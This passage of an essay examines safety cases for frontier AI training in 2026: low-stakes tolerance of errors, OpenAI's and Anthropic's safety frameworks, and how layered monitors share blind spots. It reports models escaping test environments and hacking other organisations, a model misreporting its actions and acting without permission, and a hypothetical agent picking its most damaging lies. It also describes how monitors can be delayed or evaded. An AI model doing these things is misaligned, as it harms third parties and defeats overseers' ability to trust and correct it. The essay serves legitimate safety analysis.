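3. The agent won't become much less honest in use, because developers keep training it.
4. The setting in which it works can tolerate some errors.

The sketch therefore doesn't require the agent to be honest on every input. Its last two conditions closely follow Christiano's low-stakes setting, where continued training limits the number of errors and the context limits the damage they do.

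A good record in debates is not enough to meet the first condition. Training reinforces only behaviour that the agent tries, so an agent that deliberately never tried certain strategies could keep its existing behaviour and still do well against opponents who also never tried them. The sketch therefore assumes some guarantee that the agent will explore widely enough for training to find the best strategies. This guarantee doesn't have to cover every possible input, but it does have to hold for an agent trying to steer its own training.

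The fourth condition also still concerns the worst case. Suppose the agent runs 1,000 experiments a week and lies about 1% of them. Ten false results scattered across different projects may do little harm, because other researchers repeat the important experiments. But all ten could instead concern the test the company uses to decide whether to trust the agent's successor. The agent is equally honest on average in both cases. To meet the fourth condition, developers have to show that the company could tolerate the ten most damaging lies the agent might choose, or that the agent couldn't choose them.

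### What developers required in 2026

OpenAI began using the language of safety cases after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, cites that incident as one of two developments that highlighted the growing risks. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it assessed the model's behaviour and checked its safeguards.

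In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that safety cases for AI would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models develop complex new behaviour at each level of capability.

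The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines in more detail. Developers should clean up training data, penalise models that exploit their tests, and track whether models recognise that someone is testing them, with thresholds that would block further progress. They should also have a live monitor that catches most misaligned actions and can pause a run automatically, and keep unalterable records of what agents do.

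The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to models in use. They include "worst-case stress tests" (thezvi, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*), which can miss failures just as adversarial training can.

That month OpenAI also abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, the model was less honest in tests than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools that might be unsafe. OpenAI hoped to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning.

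Honesty about past actions and respect for the limits of a task are close to what Christiano meant by corrigibility. But OpenAI compared the model's test results with those of an earlier model. It judged the model unacceptable because such failures had become too common, and planned to train again from the same base.

By November, OpenAI was describing a combination of safeguards. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) says that "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" during research. OpenAI therefore relied more on isolation and monitoring while training a model, and gave alignment more weight once the model had broader access. At each stage, it asked whether the safeguards together were sufficient for the model's abilities and access. It had also stopped giving frontier models live internet access during training, and used teams of its strongest models to look for ways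 out of the isolated environment.

The same month, OpenAI let four outside organisations begin assessing its models and safeguards. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that Apollo Research's part is to assess four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The second and third claims concern what testers or users have observed, but the fourth also has to hold for attempts that haven't happened yet. If such reasoning were always detectable, developers could tolerate a model that sometimes tried to subvert them, provided they could stop it in time.

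OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman later proposed a similar standard for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they say developers should demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to cross a set level of capability. At the first level, the criteria would focus on whether people can monitor the models. They also argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. On that view, even a guarantee that a model always behaves acceptably might not be enough.

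Anthropic's approach leaves more to judgment. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, describes version 3 of the company's plan for managing risk from more capable models as relying on a strong argument about safety instead of fixed requirements. Anthropic also plans to publish reports on the overall risk every three to six months, including the threats it has considered, its evidence and its precautions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero" (quoted by thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*), but he thinks the right choices can make them very small.

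None of these standards requires a guarantee over all inputs. That is sensible in one respect, because no known method could provide one, and a requirement that nobody can meet doesn't help developers distinguish careful projects from reckless ones. But a standard that developers can meet may not be strict enough for the systems they apply it to.

### Irreversible actions and shared blind spots

Tolerating errors is easiest to justify when people can undo them, but developers are giving models more access to systems where people often can't. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* describes a long series of incidents in the summer of 2026 in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped their test environments and sometimes hacked other organisations. Retraining a model afterwards doesn't retrieve information it has already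 sent to strangers.

These incidents also undermine the idea that training is low-stakes. Christiano's argument allows a model to make mistakes while it learns, as long as the mistakes stay small. But a model that can get out of its test environment can do damage before anyone decides whether to release it. The security researcher Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, argued that developers should run reinforcement learning only if they can guarantee that it won't interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses, and that any difficulty in doing so is the laboratory's problem.

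Thezvi took a middle position. Some interference might be acceptable if OpenAI could easily pay for any damage, and did pay, but the situation would be very different if the damage had no limit and might "wreck the internet". In Christiano's terms, the disagreement is about ρ. To justify tolerating a few failures, developers need both a low failure rate and good evidence about how much harm the worst of those failures could do.

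The delay k also matters, and it can be long relative to how fast an agent acts. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI found that OpenAI was monitoring about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, but with a delay of about 30 minutes. By then, a change to the code might already be in use. The live monitoring that OpenAI proposed in September would shorten this delay, but it would still have to recognise the dangerous action in time.

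OpenAI's answer is to use several layers of protection, so that one layer can catch what another misses. Suppose there are four layers, and each misses one dangerous action in 100. If their failures are independent, all four miss only one dangerous action in 100 million. But if one dangerous action in 1,000 exploits a weakness that all the layers share, at least one in 1,000 gets through, which is 100,000 times as many. Language models' errors often coincide, so an AI monitor may well have the same weakness as the AI it monitors.

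Layers can share a weakness even if they work in different ways. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers pointed out that people who review an agent's code also read the agent's explanation of it, which makes their review less independent. Agents also write more of the company's code and tests over time. Help Net Security explains that if the agents have consistent blind spots, these can carry over into the tests meant to catch them. A new model can also behave differently from its predecessor while the monitor still applies the old standard.

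Several safeguards depend on reading a model's reasoning. Mediafax reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and OpenAI has found that monitoring generally gets harder as models become more capable. If a model's written reasoning stopped showing what the model was doing, live monitors would miss more, investigators would learn less from its records, and Apollo's claim about detectability would be harder to support. Counting these safeguards as separate protections would then make the whole system look much safer than it is.

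Developers have to attack all the layers at once to find out whether they fail together. OpenAI does this when it has its strongest models try to break out, which is a much more realistic test than checking each layer separately. But those models may miss some weaknesses or not report the ones they find, and the monitors may also fail to recognise an attack that none of the models found.
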